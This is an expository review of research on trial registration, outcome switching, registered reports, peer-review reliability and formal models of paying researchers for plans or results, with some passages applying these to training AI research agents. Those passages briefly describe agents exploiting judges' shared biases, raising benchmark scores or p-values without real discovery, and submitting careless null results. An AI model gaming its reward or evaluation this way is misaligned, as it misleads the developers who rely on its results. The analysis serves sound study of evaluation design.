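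Acupuncture trials show no consistent gap either. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers 169 trials that specified a primary outcome. That outcome was significant in 53 percent of registered trials and 56 percent of unregistered ones. It was significant in 58 percent of trials registered before they began and 51 percent of all the others.

These comparisons do not support an effect as large as the drop in the heart trials. But they may understate what registration can do, because it leaves many researchers nearly as free as they would be without it.

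### Late and missing registrations

A registry entry limits researchers only if they write it before they know the results. Those who register a finished trial can enter whichever outcome gave a favorable result.

Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 reviews that had checked 8,773 published trials against the registries. They estimate that 53 percent of the trials were registered (confidence interval 46 to 59 percent) and that only 20 percent were registered before they began. The overall share registered rose from about 25 percent for trials published in 2005 to 52 percent for those published in 2015, so around half of published trials were still unregistered a decade after journals announced the requirement.

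Some journals that require trials to be registered in advance have still published trials that were not. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examines five psychiatry journals with this rule. Of the 181 trials subject to it, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late, so 45 percent did not comply. Half of the late registrations came a year or more after the trial started.

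More recent figures from one specialty are better. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in gastroenterology and hepatology journals from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 86 percent were registered, and 69 percent were registered in advance. Gastroenterology may not be typical, and the share of registered trials did not rise over the five years.

### Switched outcomes

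Researchers who register a trial in time can still report a different outcome from the one they registered. In one eye trial, for example, the registered primary outcome was sharpness of vision at six months, but the published paper reported the share of participants who became short-sighted over three years.

That example comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, nearly all in medicine. It estimates that 29 to 37 percent of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. These include outcomes that authors dropped, added, demoted to secondary status or measured at a different time. For secondary outcomes, the estimate is 50 to 75 percent. The audits varied so much that a new one could plausibly find primary-outcome discrepancies in 10 to 68 percent of studies.

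Changing the plan can be reasonable if researchers explain the change, but only 4 to 19 percent of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. In the audits that checked the direction of changes, 49 to 66 percent of discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. If that share applies to primary outcomes, roughly one trial in five changed its primary outcome in a way that favoured significance.

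A smaller set of seven audits seems to contradict this. Papers with a discrepancy were no more likely to contain significant results than papers without one, and possibly less likely. But researchers whose planned outcome was significant have little reason to replace it. Those who switch probably start with more null results than average, so they could gain many positive results by switching and still end up with about as many as everyone else.

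In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five of the most prestigious medical journals prevent undeclared changes to a trial's planned outcomes. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* all endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors must report every planned outcome and declare any change. For six weeks in late 2015, the researchers compared each new trial in these journals with its protocol or registry entry, and sent the journal a correction letter whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy.

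Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials. Trial authors correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. These figures count only undeclared changes, because the team accepted any declared change.

In some of the 58 trials, the main result was not compromised. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, researchers reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, yet 20 of 22 trials needed a letter, largely because they reported fewer than half of the planned secondary outcomes. Across all five journals, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome. Those omissions are more worrying, though a missing secondary outcome can also hide a null result or a side effect.

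The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 80 percent of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and the *BMJ* accepted its two as online comments. Editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Anyone could look up the original plans in the registry, but most of the journals' readers never learned that the published papers differed from them.

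### Preregistered hypotheses in sports science and psychology

Outside medicine, researchers mostly preregister by choice, and they often record a hypothesis as well as an outcome. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 papers published in 19 sports-science journals in 2024 and found that only 10 percent were preregistered. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45 percent of the 134 preregistered papers and 56 percent of the 1,072 others.

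Bennett and colleagues describe this difference as negligible on a standard measure of effect size. Yet when they planned the study, they treated a difference of about 10 points as large enough to matter in practice, and the difference they found was 11 points. The contrast is sharper for papers whose results did not support the hypothesis at all, which made up 28 percent of preregistered papers and 15 percent of the others. Partial support makes up the rest.

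They then compared the published hypotheses with the registrations. In 93 of the 134 preregistered papers (69 percent), the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one. HARKing is an obvious possible explanation, but 80 of the 93 registrations had no hypothesis, and clinical trial registries have no section for one. Some authors may have filled in the form correctly and added a hypothesis later because the journal expected it. The other 13 papers, about a quarter of those in which a comparison was possible, had a hypothesis that differed from the registered one. They are much stronger evidence that authors departed from a plan.

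Twelve papers also stated no hypothesis even though their registrations included one, and in seven of these the results did not support the registered hypothesis.

Psychologists seem to depart from their plans about as often, even though preregistration is more established in their field. Bennett and colleagues cite an audit of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52 percent left out a registered hypothesis and 57 percent added an unregistered one. A second audit, of 300 preregistered studies, found that many plans lacked detail about methods and that many researchers deviated from their plans without reporting it. A vague plan rules out few analyses, and researchers can ignore a precise one if nobody compares it with the paper. This would help explain why the preregistered psychology studies with badges or prizes had almost the same share of positive results as ordinary ones.

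In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had replicated new findings at a high rate by using practices such as preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to the editors' notice, the researchers had said that they preregistered the analyses behind their main claim when they had not. They agreed that their statements about preregistration were incorrect but disputed the editors' other concerns. The case provides little evidence about whether preregistration makes findings more replicable, but it shows that a paper on rigorous methods could pass peer review at a leading journal with a wrong description of its own plan.

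### Registered reports in biomedicine

Few biomedical researchers have used registered reports. The largest example is the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020 and tried to repeat key experiments from influential laboratory studies of cancer. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the journal *eLife* reviewed and published each plan before the experiments began, then reviewed the finished papers under the usual Stage 2 rules.

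The team originally selected 193 experiments from 53 papers. It published 29 registered reports covering 87 experiments, and completed 50 experiments from 23 of the reports. Seventeen of those reports led to separate papers in *eLife*, and a single paper covered the results from the other six. The accepted plans therefore led to published results whatever the outcome, but only where the team could finish the work, and it completed no experiments for six of the 29 plans.

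Many of the difficulties arose before the team had a plan to follow. None of the 193 original experiments was described completely enough to repeat without asking the authors, and for 68 percent the team could not obtain the data needed to calculate a suitable sample size. In 41 percent of cases, the authors gave little or no help or never replied.

Other problems appeared only in the laboratory. Two thirds of the peer-reviewed protocols needed changes once work began, and the team managed to make only 41 percent of those changes. Expert reviewers evidently could not foresee how cells, animals and reagents would behave. Under a rule that treated every departure from the plan as misconduct, most of this project would have counted as misconduct. An audit that only counts differences between plan and paper doesn't show whether researchers made a change to get the experiment to work or to get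 a more favorable result.

Health journals that offer registered reports have struggled to attract them. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* (Norris, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) names two health psychology journals that offer the format, the *British Journal of Health Psychology* and *Psychology & Health*, and a third, *Health Psychology Bulletin*, that used to. The *Bulletin* expressly welcomed null findings and replications, but it closed in June 2023 because it received too few submissions.

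*Health Psychology and Behavioral Medicine* introduced registered reports in May 2024 with a special collection that also invited data notes, which are short descriptions of a shared data set. Toomey and Norris (2025) report in *Moving towards openness* that the organisers advertised the call and invited more than 100 researchers, but received ten submissions. The collection published five data notes and a guide to the new formats. By July 2025 the journal had accepted one registered report at Stage 1 and published none. Toomey and Norris blame unfamiliarity with the format and the time researchers expect it to take. They add that the journal's staff had trouble fitting the one registered report into their usual procedures.

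The disappointing response suggests that a promise to publish null results will not draw many researchers by itself, although one journal's first year is a small sample and a Stage 1 plan can easily take longer than that to become a finished paper. Medicine has therefore produced too few registered reports for anyone to compare their share of null results with that of ordinary trials, as Scheel and colleagues did in psychology.

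### What a plan achieves when nobody checks it

Most peer reviewers don't compare a paper with its plan, though they are the obvious people to do it. Bennett and colleagues report that among 201 preregistered papers with public reviews in the *PLOS* journals, only 18 percent of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10 percent discussed how it related to the manuscript. *Discrepancy review* (2022) cites a survey in which about a third of clinical trial reviewers said they looked at the registration. Reminding reviewers may not be enough. The review of 89 audits mentions a later trial in which researchers sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, with no detectable effect on discrepancies.

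Assigning one person to check manuscripts against their registrations seems more promising. *Discrepancy review* describes a pilot in which a team of researchers compared 21 manuscripts with their registrations for two journals, *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* and the *European Journal of Personality*. They listed the differences and recommended how authors could remove or disclose them. Authors addressed most of the comments, and none of those involved opposed a full trial. But the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the discrepancies would have been published without it.

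The team first used a checklist of 18 items, which took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial and 210 minutes for a study on the Open Science Framework, a general research repository. Two reviewers using the same checklist often disagreed about how serious a discrepancy was, partly because the registrations were vaguer than the team had expected. A shorter set of eight questions cut the times to 28 and 50 minutes. That is little compared with the work of running a trial, and software may cut it further. Recruiting journals was harder, since only two of the 18 the team approached sent manuscripts.

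Even an unchecked plan creates a record, without which these audits would have been impossible, and it may restrain researchers who think someone might look. The 11-point gap in sports science could reflect that restraint or a tendency for more careful researchers to preregister. But readers may also trust a preregistered paper more than its authors' conduct justifies.

*COMPare* suggests that checking papers against their registered plans after publication comes too late to correct much, even when the evidence is public and the error is plain. The check has more force while the journal can still reject the paper or insist on an explanation. In a registered report, Stage 2 review makes this check before publication, and the researchers know from the start that it is coming.

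## Whether reviewers can judge a study before its results exist

Holding researchers to a plan is worthwhile only if reviewers can tell a good plan from a bad one. The same is true of rewarding AI research agents for their study designs. If the judges mistook polished plans for sound ones, training would teach the agents to write polished plans.

### Expert ratings of registered reports

*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) provides the most direct evidence on how experts rate registered reports. Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead author as a registered report, and the other half appeared in the same journal as one, on a similar topic and at about the same time. Soderberg and Errington had both worked at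 the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format.

Each researcher rated one registered report and one of its matched papers, in random order. They read each paper in three steps and gave scores after each one:

| What the raters had just read | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, preliminary evidence and methods of the paper's last study | 8 | Rigour of the methods, novelty of the question, importance whatever the results |
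| Results and discussion of that study | 7 | Rigour of the analysis, what the study taught them, importance of the findings |
| Title and abstract | 4 | Overall quality, whether the findings would inspire new research |

Registered reports scored higher on average than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They scored substantially higher for rigour of methods and analysis and for overall quality, but only slightly higher for novelty and for inspiring new research. For those last two criteria, the uncertainty ranges ran from a modest advantage for registered reports to a slight advantage for ordinary papers, so a large loss of novelty is unlikely. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*, a review of open-science practices in psychology, also describes the two kinds of paper as comparable in creativity.

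The first eight scores are the most relevant to a design reward, because raters gave them before reading the results. But journals had already reviewed, revised and accepted all 29 plans, so we can't tell from the scores whether reviewers had picked the better plans. Matching on the lead author only partly deals with self-selection, since the same person can be more careful with one project than another. The scores also weren't checked against anything beyond the raters' own opinions, such as whether the findings held up when someone repeated the study.

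The raters were only partly blind to the format, although Norris and colleagues describe them as blind. Registered reports often justify their sample size at length and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones, so a rater who knew the format could probably have recognised some of them. A rater who approved of the format might then have scored them generously. But registered reports also did better among raters who called themselves neutral or sceptical about the format, so enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

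### Reviewing without results in political science

In 2015 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited authors to submit either a plan for a study they had not yet run or a finished paper with the results removed. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), who edited the resulting special issue, describe the pilot in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*. They received 19 submissions, nine of which were preregistered plans for future studies. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight submissions without review, and three of the remaining ten were published.

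Of the 43 reviewers the editors invited, 16 (37 percent) declined, compared with the journal's usual 47 percent. The editors had also worried that reviewers would do the work carelessly, but the journal's regular editors thought the reviews were better than average. With no statistical results to criticize, reviewers concentrated on the theory and the hypotheses. They disliked long lists of ambiguous hypotheses, some of which would probably succeed by chance, a practice Findley and colleagues call hypothesis trolling.

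Reviewers had much more trouble deciding what a null result would mean. Findley and colleagues explain that null results are harder to defend even when everyone is fair, because low power and random measurement error mostly produce false nulls, while confounding can produce false nulls as well as false positives. An author can also argue that a significant result survived noisy data and several alternative analyses. That argument doesn't work for a null result, because further null results may only come from the same flaw.

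No one reviewed the same ten papers with the results included, so the pilot can't show that hiding the results improved the reviews. Reviewers may have made more effort because the project was unusual. The journal's regular editors were not fully convinced, and Ansell and Samuels (2016) gave their own commentary, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research*, the subtitle "A Cautionary Note".

Some reviewers dislike judging a study without seeing its data. The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins said in *A conversation on bringing the Registered Report format to Nature Communications* that he found this frustrating at first and was less satisfied with his review than usual. He thought specialists in experimental design, statistics and modelling would find it easier.

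A later project in Germany used full registered reports. The team behind the German Longitudinal Election Study, a large voter survey, published its 2021 questionnaires before collecting the data and invited researchers to plan analyses of answers that did not yet exist. Bucher, Stroppe and colleagues (2022), in *Special Issue Introduction*, report that they received 32 abstracts and encouraged 17. Researchers then submitted 13 Stage 1 manuscripts, with the final deadline on the day before the election. Seven received in-principle acceptance, and all seven were published.

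An American contest on the 2016 presidential election had done much worse. Nine political science journals agreed to consider plans for analysing a national election survey. Researchers preregistered more than 50 plans, but only two papers resulted. The organisers suspected that many entrants were early in their careers and lacked the experience to carry out their ideas. The German team therefore gave feedback on every abstract and stayed in close contact with authors and reviewers. They also controlled the release of the data, so they could ensure that reviews arrived before anyone saw any results.

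Neither project tested whether reviewers had chosen the right plans. That would require running the rejected plans too and comparing the outcomes, which few people would pay for. Randomised trials of the review process can show whether withholding results changes what journals publish, but not whether the chosen plans were better science. The Scientist reported that the journal *BMC Psychology* would run what it described as the first randomised trial of results-free review. *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a set of trials that the Center for Open Science has organised inside journals. These test a smaller change, in which authors whose reviewers ask for new work submit a plan for it, and editors commit to a decision before the new results exist.

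### Safe questions and long shots

In the pilot, Findley and colleagues found that reviewers put overwhelming emphasis on consistent theory and important questions, and that work without a theory stood very little chance. They had worried beforehand that reviewers who couldn't see results might reward technical neatness and neglect whether the question mattered. They had also worried that authors might avoid risky predictions and pick questions for which any answer would be interesting. Before they knew the results, the researchers in Soderberg and Errington's study also rated registered reports slightly higher, on average, for the importance of the research.

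Findley and colleagues argue that reviewers may forgive an implausible theory if the data seem to support it, but not if the result is null. Their example is a hypothesis that sunspots influence social movements. A reviewer who sees only the plan has no striking finding to weigh against the implausibility and will probably reject the study.

That is partly a good thing. Suppose that 5 percent of such hypotheses are true and that researchers test them with 80 percent power. Of every 1,000 tests, 40 would correctly find an effect and about 48 would find one by chance, so most of the positive results would be false. Reviewers who judge by results would accept many of these false positives. But reviewers who reject all 1,000 plans would also lose the 40 real discoveries, some of which might be worth more than a volume of safe papers. This loss wouldn't appear in the novelty ratings, which covered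 only accepted papers. A later section covers theorists' models of when reviewers become too conservative in this way.

The format can also narrow the choice of topics for practical reasons. Researchers in the German project had to submit abstracts more than two months before the election, while the campaign was still quiet, and most proposed general questions about voters rather than ones specific to 2021. Researchers who develop their ideas during fieldwork have little to put in a plan, and none of the submissions to the *Comparative Political Studies* pilot used qualitative methods. Almost all were experiments or statistical comparisons across many cases.

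### How far reviewers agree

Even if reviewers judge well on average, they may disagree so much that a plan's acceptance depends on who reads it. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice measured reviewer disagreement by having two separate committees review the same papers.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the NIPS machine learning conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. This was better than chance, since each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and random choices at that rate would have produced about 64 disagreements. Still, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

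The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent. The organisers estimated that repeating the reviews would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Their analysis also suggested that making the conference more selective would make its choices more arbitrary.

These committees saw complete papers with results, so the figures are only indirect evidence about how well reviewers would agree on plans, and that agreement could be worse. Reviewers in computing often look for an improvement on a benchmark, which gives them a common standard. In *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, a report on a 2023 seminar, Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers of research on search engines and related systems reject insightful papers that show no gain in performance, and they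 propose results-blind review as a remedy. Without the gain to look at, reviewers might agree less often because each would have to weigh the theory and method for themselves.

Reviewers could also agree more about plans than about conference submissions. A conference committee accepts a fixed share of submissions, so it often has to choose between papers of nearly equal merit. A Stage 1 reviewer decides whether one plan meets a standard, and can ask for a larger sample or a missing control before deciding. Two reviewers may agree on what needs fixing even if they would rank the plans differently.

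Grant panels are a closer comparison, because they judge proposals before any results exist. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites several studies that found little correlation between reviewers on grant panels, and others with similar findings for journals and conferences. Grant reviewers also consider the applicant's record and the likely benefits of the work, so they can disagree about more than the design.

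Averaging helps. Suppose that the scores of two individual reviewers correlate at 0.3, an illustrative figure. The average score of *k* reviewers would then correlate with that of another *k* reviewers at

0.3*k* / (1 + 0.3(*k* − 1))

The correlation is 0.56 with three reviewers, the typical number for a journal, and 0.84 with twelve. Soderberg and Errington's study had about twelve raters for each registered report, so it could detect differences in rigour that three reviewers might easily miss.

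The same arithmetic applies to a reward for study design. Random disagreement between judges would slow an agent's training, and a developer could reduce this noise by averaging more scores. Averaging doesn't remove a bias the judges share, such as a preference for long methods sections, and an agent trained on their scores would learn to exploit it.

### Tying funding to the plan

Researchers who want to publish a registered report usually need funding first, so they write a grant application, wait for a decision, then write a Stage 1 manuscript and wait again. Since 2017, some funders and journals have tried to combine the two reviews. Norris and colleagues explain that the partners consider funding and publication at the same time, so researchers don't have to prepare separate applications. Successful applicants receive the money and in-principle acceptance together.

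How much reviewing a joint system saves depends on how many applicants the funder rejects. Suppose 100 researchers apply, 20 win funding and each proposal needs three reviews. Separate systems would need 300 reviews for the funder and 60 for the journal. A joint system would need only 300, a saving of 17 percent. But all 100 applicants would have to write a plan detailed enough for Stage 1, including the 80 who are not funded, and each review would take longer. If the journal looks only at applications that the funder has already approved, fewer people do unnecessary work, but authors have to wait for two rounds of review.

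Clinical researchers also need approval from an ethics committee and sometimes from a regulator. Some ethics committees approve only an exact protocol, so if a journal reviewer asks for a change, the researchers have to go back to the committee. Combining these reviews would shorten the process, but every party would have to agree on one document. Grants also tend to cover several years of work in which later studies depend on earlier ones, whereas a Stage 1 plan can cover only work that researchers can already specify.

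Journals can speed up review if enough people cooperate. In 2020 *Royal Society Open Science* set up a network of reviewers who agreed to respond within 24 to 48 hours to plans related to COVID-19. Nearly 900 scientists joined, and 11 other journals signed up. The German election team recruited reviewers through a public call before any manuscripts arrived, gave them about two weeks each, and went from abstracts to finished papers in about 12 months. Both projects relied on unusual goodwill, the first during a pandemic and the second for only 13 manuscripts.

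A journal could also book reviewers for a fixed date, perhaps six weeks ahead, based on a short outline, and the authors would write the full plan in the meantime. The authors would then not have to wait for reviewers, but the reviewers would still have to assess the plan.

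## Formal models of paying researchers for design or for results

Theorists have modelled several problems that arise when journals reward researchers for their plans or for their results, including why reviewers of plans might reject bold hypotheses that are true. In most of these models, the researcher knows something that reviewers or readers don't, and the theorists work out how the researcher will behave under different rewards.

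### Why reviewers of plans favour cautious studies

In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom assume that scientists value a study by how much it shifts beliefs. A study's expected value is the average value of the shifts its possible results would cause, weighted by the probability of each result. People disagree about these probabilities, so this value depends on whose are used. A researcher who submits a finished paper can choose the study using her own probabilities, because reviewers will see the result, whereas one who submits a plan depends on the reviewers' probabilities.

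Gross and Bergstrom give the example of an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70 percent of researchers are sure that there is no life and 30 percent are sure that there is. Learning that one was wrong is worth 1, and having one's belief confirmed is worth 0. A researcher who is sure that Mars is lifeless expects to surprise 30 percent of her colleagues, so a finished paper is worth 0.3 to her. It is worth 0.7 to a researcher who is sure that there is life. Reviewers of a plan who care only about what they would learn themselves value it at 0, since each expects to be proved right. If they consider what the whole field would learn, they value it at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average.

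The same thing happens with less extreme beliefs. Gross and Bergstrom use a standard score for forecasts, the squared distance between the probability someone gave and the truth. Suppose that an experiment will settle a question, that reviewers give the hypothesis probability *r* and that the researcher gives it probability *p*. Then

value the researcher expects from a finished paper = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

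value the reviewers expect from the plan = *r*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure of a hypothesis to which reviewers give a 20 percent chance. The finished paper is worth 0.58 to her, while the plan is worth 0.16 to the reviewers. A question on which everyone is evenly split is worth 0.25 by either measure. She would therefore pursue the hypothesis the reviewers doubt if journals judged results, and the evenly split question if they judged plans.

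Gross and Bergstrom expect registered reports to favour cautious studies for this reason, though they don't claim that science would be worse off. The model can't settle that, because it doesn't specify whether the researcher or the reviewers are right. Reviewers of plans will miss a discovery if the researcher's 90 percent comes from real insight, but 0.16 is the better estimate if she is overconfident.

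They also find that the instructions to reviewers matter. Reviewers who ask what they would learn themselves will avoid studies that could resolve a controversy, because each side expects the results to support its view. Reviewers who ask what the field would learn will favour such studies, unless the two sides hold their views too firmly for the evidence to change them. A journal that offers registered reports could therefore reduce the problem by asking Stage 1 reviewers what the field would learn.

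Research on grant review suggests that reviewers penalise risk. *Peer review*, a study of how risk affects scores, found that reviewers of good proposals responded more to the risks than to the strengths. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, cite a study of the European Research Council in which applicants with a history of high-risk research did worse than those with conventional records. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, when panels had only a short description and a CV. Schweiger and colleagues think the finding needs more confirmation.

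Averaging scores may also make reviewers look more cautious than they are. In a choice experiment in *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects that divided reviewers, and this preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. It weakened when budgets were tighter but did not disappear.

One remedy is a golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given reviewers such a vote since 2017. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 rejected submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later received about as many citations as papers chosen by lottery. Papers with the highest average scores did 7.75 percentile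 points better. The result gives little reason to trust a lone supporter, although these were finished papers rather than proposals, and average citations may miss the rare breakthrough that would justify the risk.

The researcher's confidence is harder to judge than a reviewer's. Gross and Bergstrom treat each study as a one-off, so reviewers have no record of whether her past hunches were right. A developer could build such a record for an AI research agent by asking it for the probability of each possible result before every experiment, then scoring the forecasts over thousands of runs. An agent with a good record could earn credit for a plan that reviewers doubted. The record would be less useful for judging an unusual idea, since most of it would come from ordinary experiments.

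### The case for rewarding surprising results

Gross and Bergstrom took the premise that research is valuable when it changes beliefs partly from Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy's *Which findings should be published?* (2022). That paper gives the best argument for paying more for surprising results than for nulls. In its model, a journal decides whether to publish a finding, and the public then chooses a policy based on what it believes. Because journal space and readers' attention are limited, a finding that leaves the public's choice unchanged isn't worth publishing, however well the researcher designed the study.

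Suppose the public expects a treatment to have no effect, with a standard deviation of 1 around that belief, and a study estimates the effect with a standard error of 1. Readers should give the study and the prior belief equal weight, so an estimate of 2 moves the expected effect to 1 and an estimate of 0.2 moves it to 0.1. If the loss from a bad policy grows with the square of the error, publishing the estimate of 2 is worth 1 and publishing the estimate of 0.2 is worth 0.01. With a publication cost of 0.25, the journal should publish only estimates above 1 or below −1.

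The rule rewards surprising results, whether positive or null. If the public had expected an effect of 2, an estimate of zero would be worth as much as the estimate of 2 was in the first case. A null result on a treatment that doctors already prescribe can therefore deserve a prominent place. Frankel and Kasy also show that a precise null result can be worth publishing for the sake of future studies, even if it changes no policy today.

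But publishing only surprising results distorts the literature. If the true effect in the example is 0.5, researchers will get a publishable estimate about 38 percent of the time, and the published estimates will average about 1.1, more than twice the true effect. Frankel and Kasy conclude that if readers want to take published estimates and significance tests at face value, journals must not select on findings, though they may select on design, as registered reports do.

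Their main argument is about which results people should read, given the studies that exist. Publication also rewards the researcher, so a journal that filters results for its readers changes what researchers do to get published. The developer of an AI agent can separate rewarding research from choosing what people read. It could reward every sound study equally, keep all the results in a database, and bring only the surprising ones to people's attention. Anyone who wanted an unbiased estimate could use the database. Attention would probably be scarcer than it is now, because agents can produce studies much faster than people can read them.

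### Hidden effort

If journals reward a null result as much as a discovery, researchers may have less reason to work hard. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models this problem with a scientific community that decides how to reward researchers, who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. The community sees only what the researchers produce, so it can't tell whether a project failed because the idea was bold or because the researcher was lazy.

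In their numerical example, effort *e* and risk *r* each run from 0 to 1. A project gives a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a publishable result is *r*, so riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The average value of a researcher's work is therefore

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

This is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5. Effort reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.1*e*². The benefit of pay grows with the square root of pay, so a researcher prefers a steady income to a gamble with the same average. The table compares several payment rules. The zeros and the figures for pay equal to value follow from the formulas, and the rest are Gross and Bergstrom's results.

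| Payment rule | Risk researchers take | Average value of their work |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay for everyone who makes full effort, with effort visible | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Same pay for everyone, with effort hidden | Any, since they make no effort | 0 |
| Same prize for every publishable result, with effort hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Pay equal to the value of the result, with effort hidden | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| The rule researchers would choose for themselves, with effort hidden | Below 0.50 | 0.20 |

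When effort is visible, the community does best to pay everyone the same whatever they find, because anyone who did the work and found nothing was unlucky. When effort is hidden, equal pay gives researchers no reason to work, so the community has to pay more for success. That discourages risky projects, which fail more often. A planner who cared only about scientific progress could restore risk-taking by offering very large rewards for major discoveries, but researchers would be worse off because many would end up with little.

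Registered reports reward null and positive results almost equally, at least with publication. Gross and Bergstrom think the format could encourage risky research by protecting researchers from the consequences of null results, although reviewers' caution about plans may discourage it. In their model, a failure is a result that nobody can publish. A sound null result in a registered report can still be published, so their argument does not show that the format makes researchers careless.

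The worry still applies, because careless work tends to produce nulls. Suppose that half of the hypotheses in a field are true, that careful researchers have 90 percent power and careless ones 30 percent, and that both have a 5 percent false positive rate. Careful researchers will get a null result 52.5 percent of the time and careless ones 82.5 percent, or about 1.6 times as often. A journal that paid less for nulls would encourage care, but it would mostly punish bad luck.

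An outcome-neutral check is a better guide to how careful the researchers were. If a positive control works 95 percent of the time for careful researchers and 50 percent of the time for careless ones, a careless researcher is ten times as likely to have a failed control. A journal can therefore reward null results safely to the extent that its checks distinguish careful work from careless work.

Replacing the researcher with an AI agent changes two of Gross and Bergstrom's assumptions. The first is that effort is hidden. A developer can log every command an agent runs, see how many times it repeated an experiment, and rerun its code. That would support equal pay for sound work, but a log of activity doesn't establish that the agent was careful. An agent could run hundreds of experiments with a measure too crude to detect the effect, and someone would still have to notice the flaw. Experiments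 are needed to test whether agents actually submit careless null results.

The second assumption is that researchers dislike uncertain income. Agents don't live on their pay, and developers usually train them to maximise average reward. If the researcher in the example cared only about average pay, then pay equal to the value of the result would lead to full effort and a risk of 0.5, the best possible outcome, even with effort hidden. Protecting researchers from bad luck is a good reason to pay people for null results, but it mostly doesn't apply to agents.

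The stronger reason to reward agents for design is that rewards for results may not reflect how valuable the results are. Gross and Bergstrom assume that the community can see how valuable a result is. In practice, a reward depends on a benchmark score or a p-value, and an agent can improve either without discovering anything.

### When a plan is the best contract

In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess model a researcher who always wants the reader to accept the finding and a sceptical reader who wants a valid test. The researcher may first send the reader a pre-analysis plan, the part of a preregistration that specifies the analysis. She then sees the data and decides which results to report. She can leave results out but can't falsify them. The reader doesn't know which results she has, because some experiments may never have taken place,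 so she can always deny having seen an unwelcome one.

Kasy and Spiess start with an experiment at two sites. Each site gives an independent estimate of the same effect with a standard error of 1. The researcher has data from the first site with probability 0.9 and from the second with probability 0.5, and she knows before seeing the data which sites she will have. The reader tests for a positive effect at the 5 percent level. The table gives the resulting error rates, with power calculated for a true effect of 2.

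| Reader's rule | False positives if there is no effect | Power if the effect is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believe whatever the researcher reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Accept the finding only if she reports both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Consider only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Have her name her sites in a plan, then test all of them together | 4.8% | 72% |

A reader who believes every report gets too many false positives, because a researcher with data from both sites can report the first, the second or both together, whichever looks best. With ten sites, the false-positive rate rises to nearly 50 percent. A reader who accepts only complete reports avoids this problem but loses most of the true findings whenever a site falls through. The plan keeps the false-positive rate below 5 percent, with almost as much power as believing every report.

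Similarly, in the general case, the reader does best to let the researcher choose any valid test in advance, and then to assume the worst about any result the test requires but she doesn't report. She knows more than the reader about which experiments are feasible and which test is likely to detect the effect. The plan uses that expertise before she has seen the data and has a reason to misrepresent what she knows.

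Kasy and Spiess also show that a plan helps only when the researcher has different aims from the reader and knows things the reader doesn't. People analysing data for their own use don't need one, since they have no reason to cheat themselves, and a researcher who wants exactly what the reader wants doesn't need one either.

Readers can see everything that a fully logged agent saw, so the agent can't hide a result. That removes one of the main reasons for a preregistered plan, because readers can require all the results. The agent may still know better than the reader which test has the most power, and the reader can safely rely on that knowledge only if the agent commits to a test before seeing the data. The log also has to be complete, and a language model may have read about a data set or benchmark during training and so know something about the results before its first logged step.

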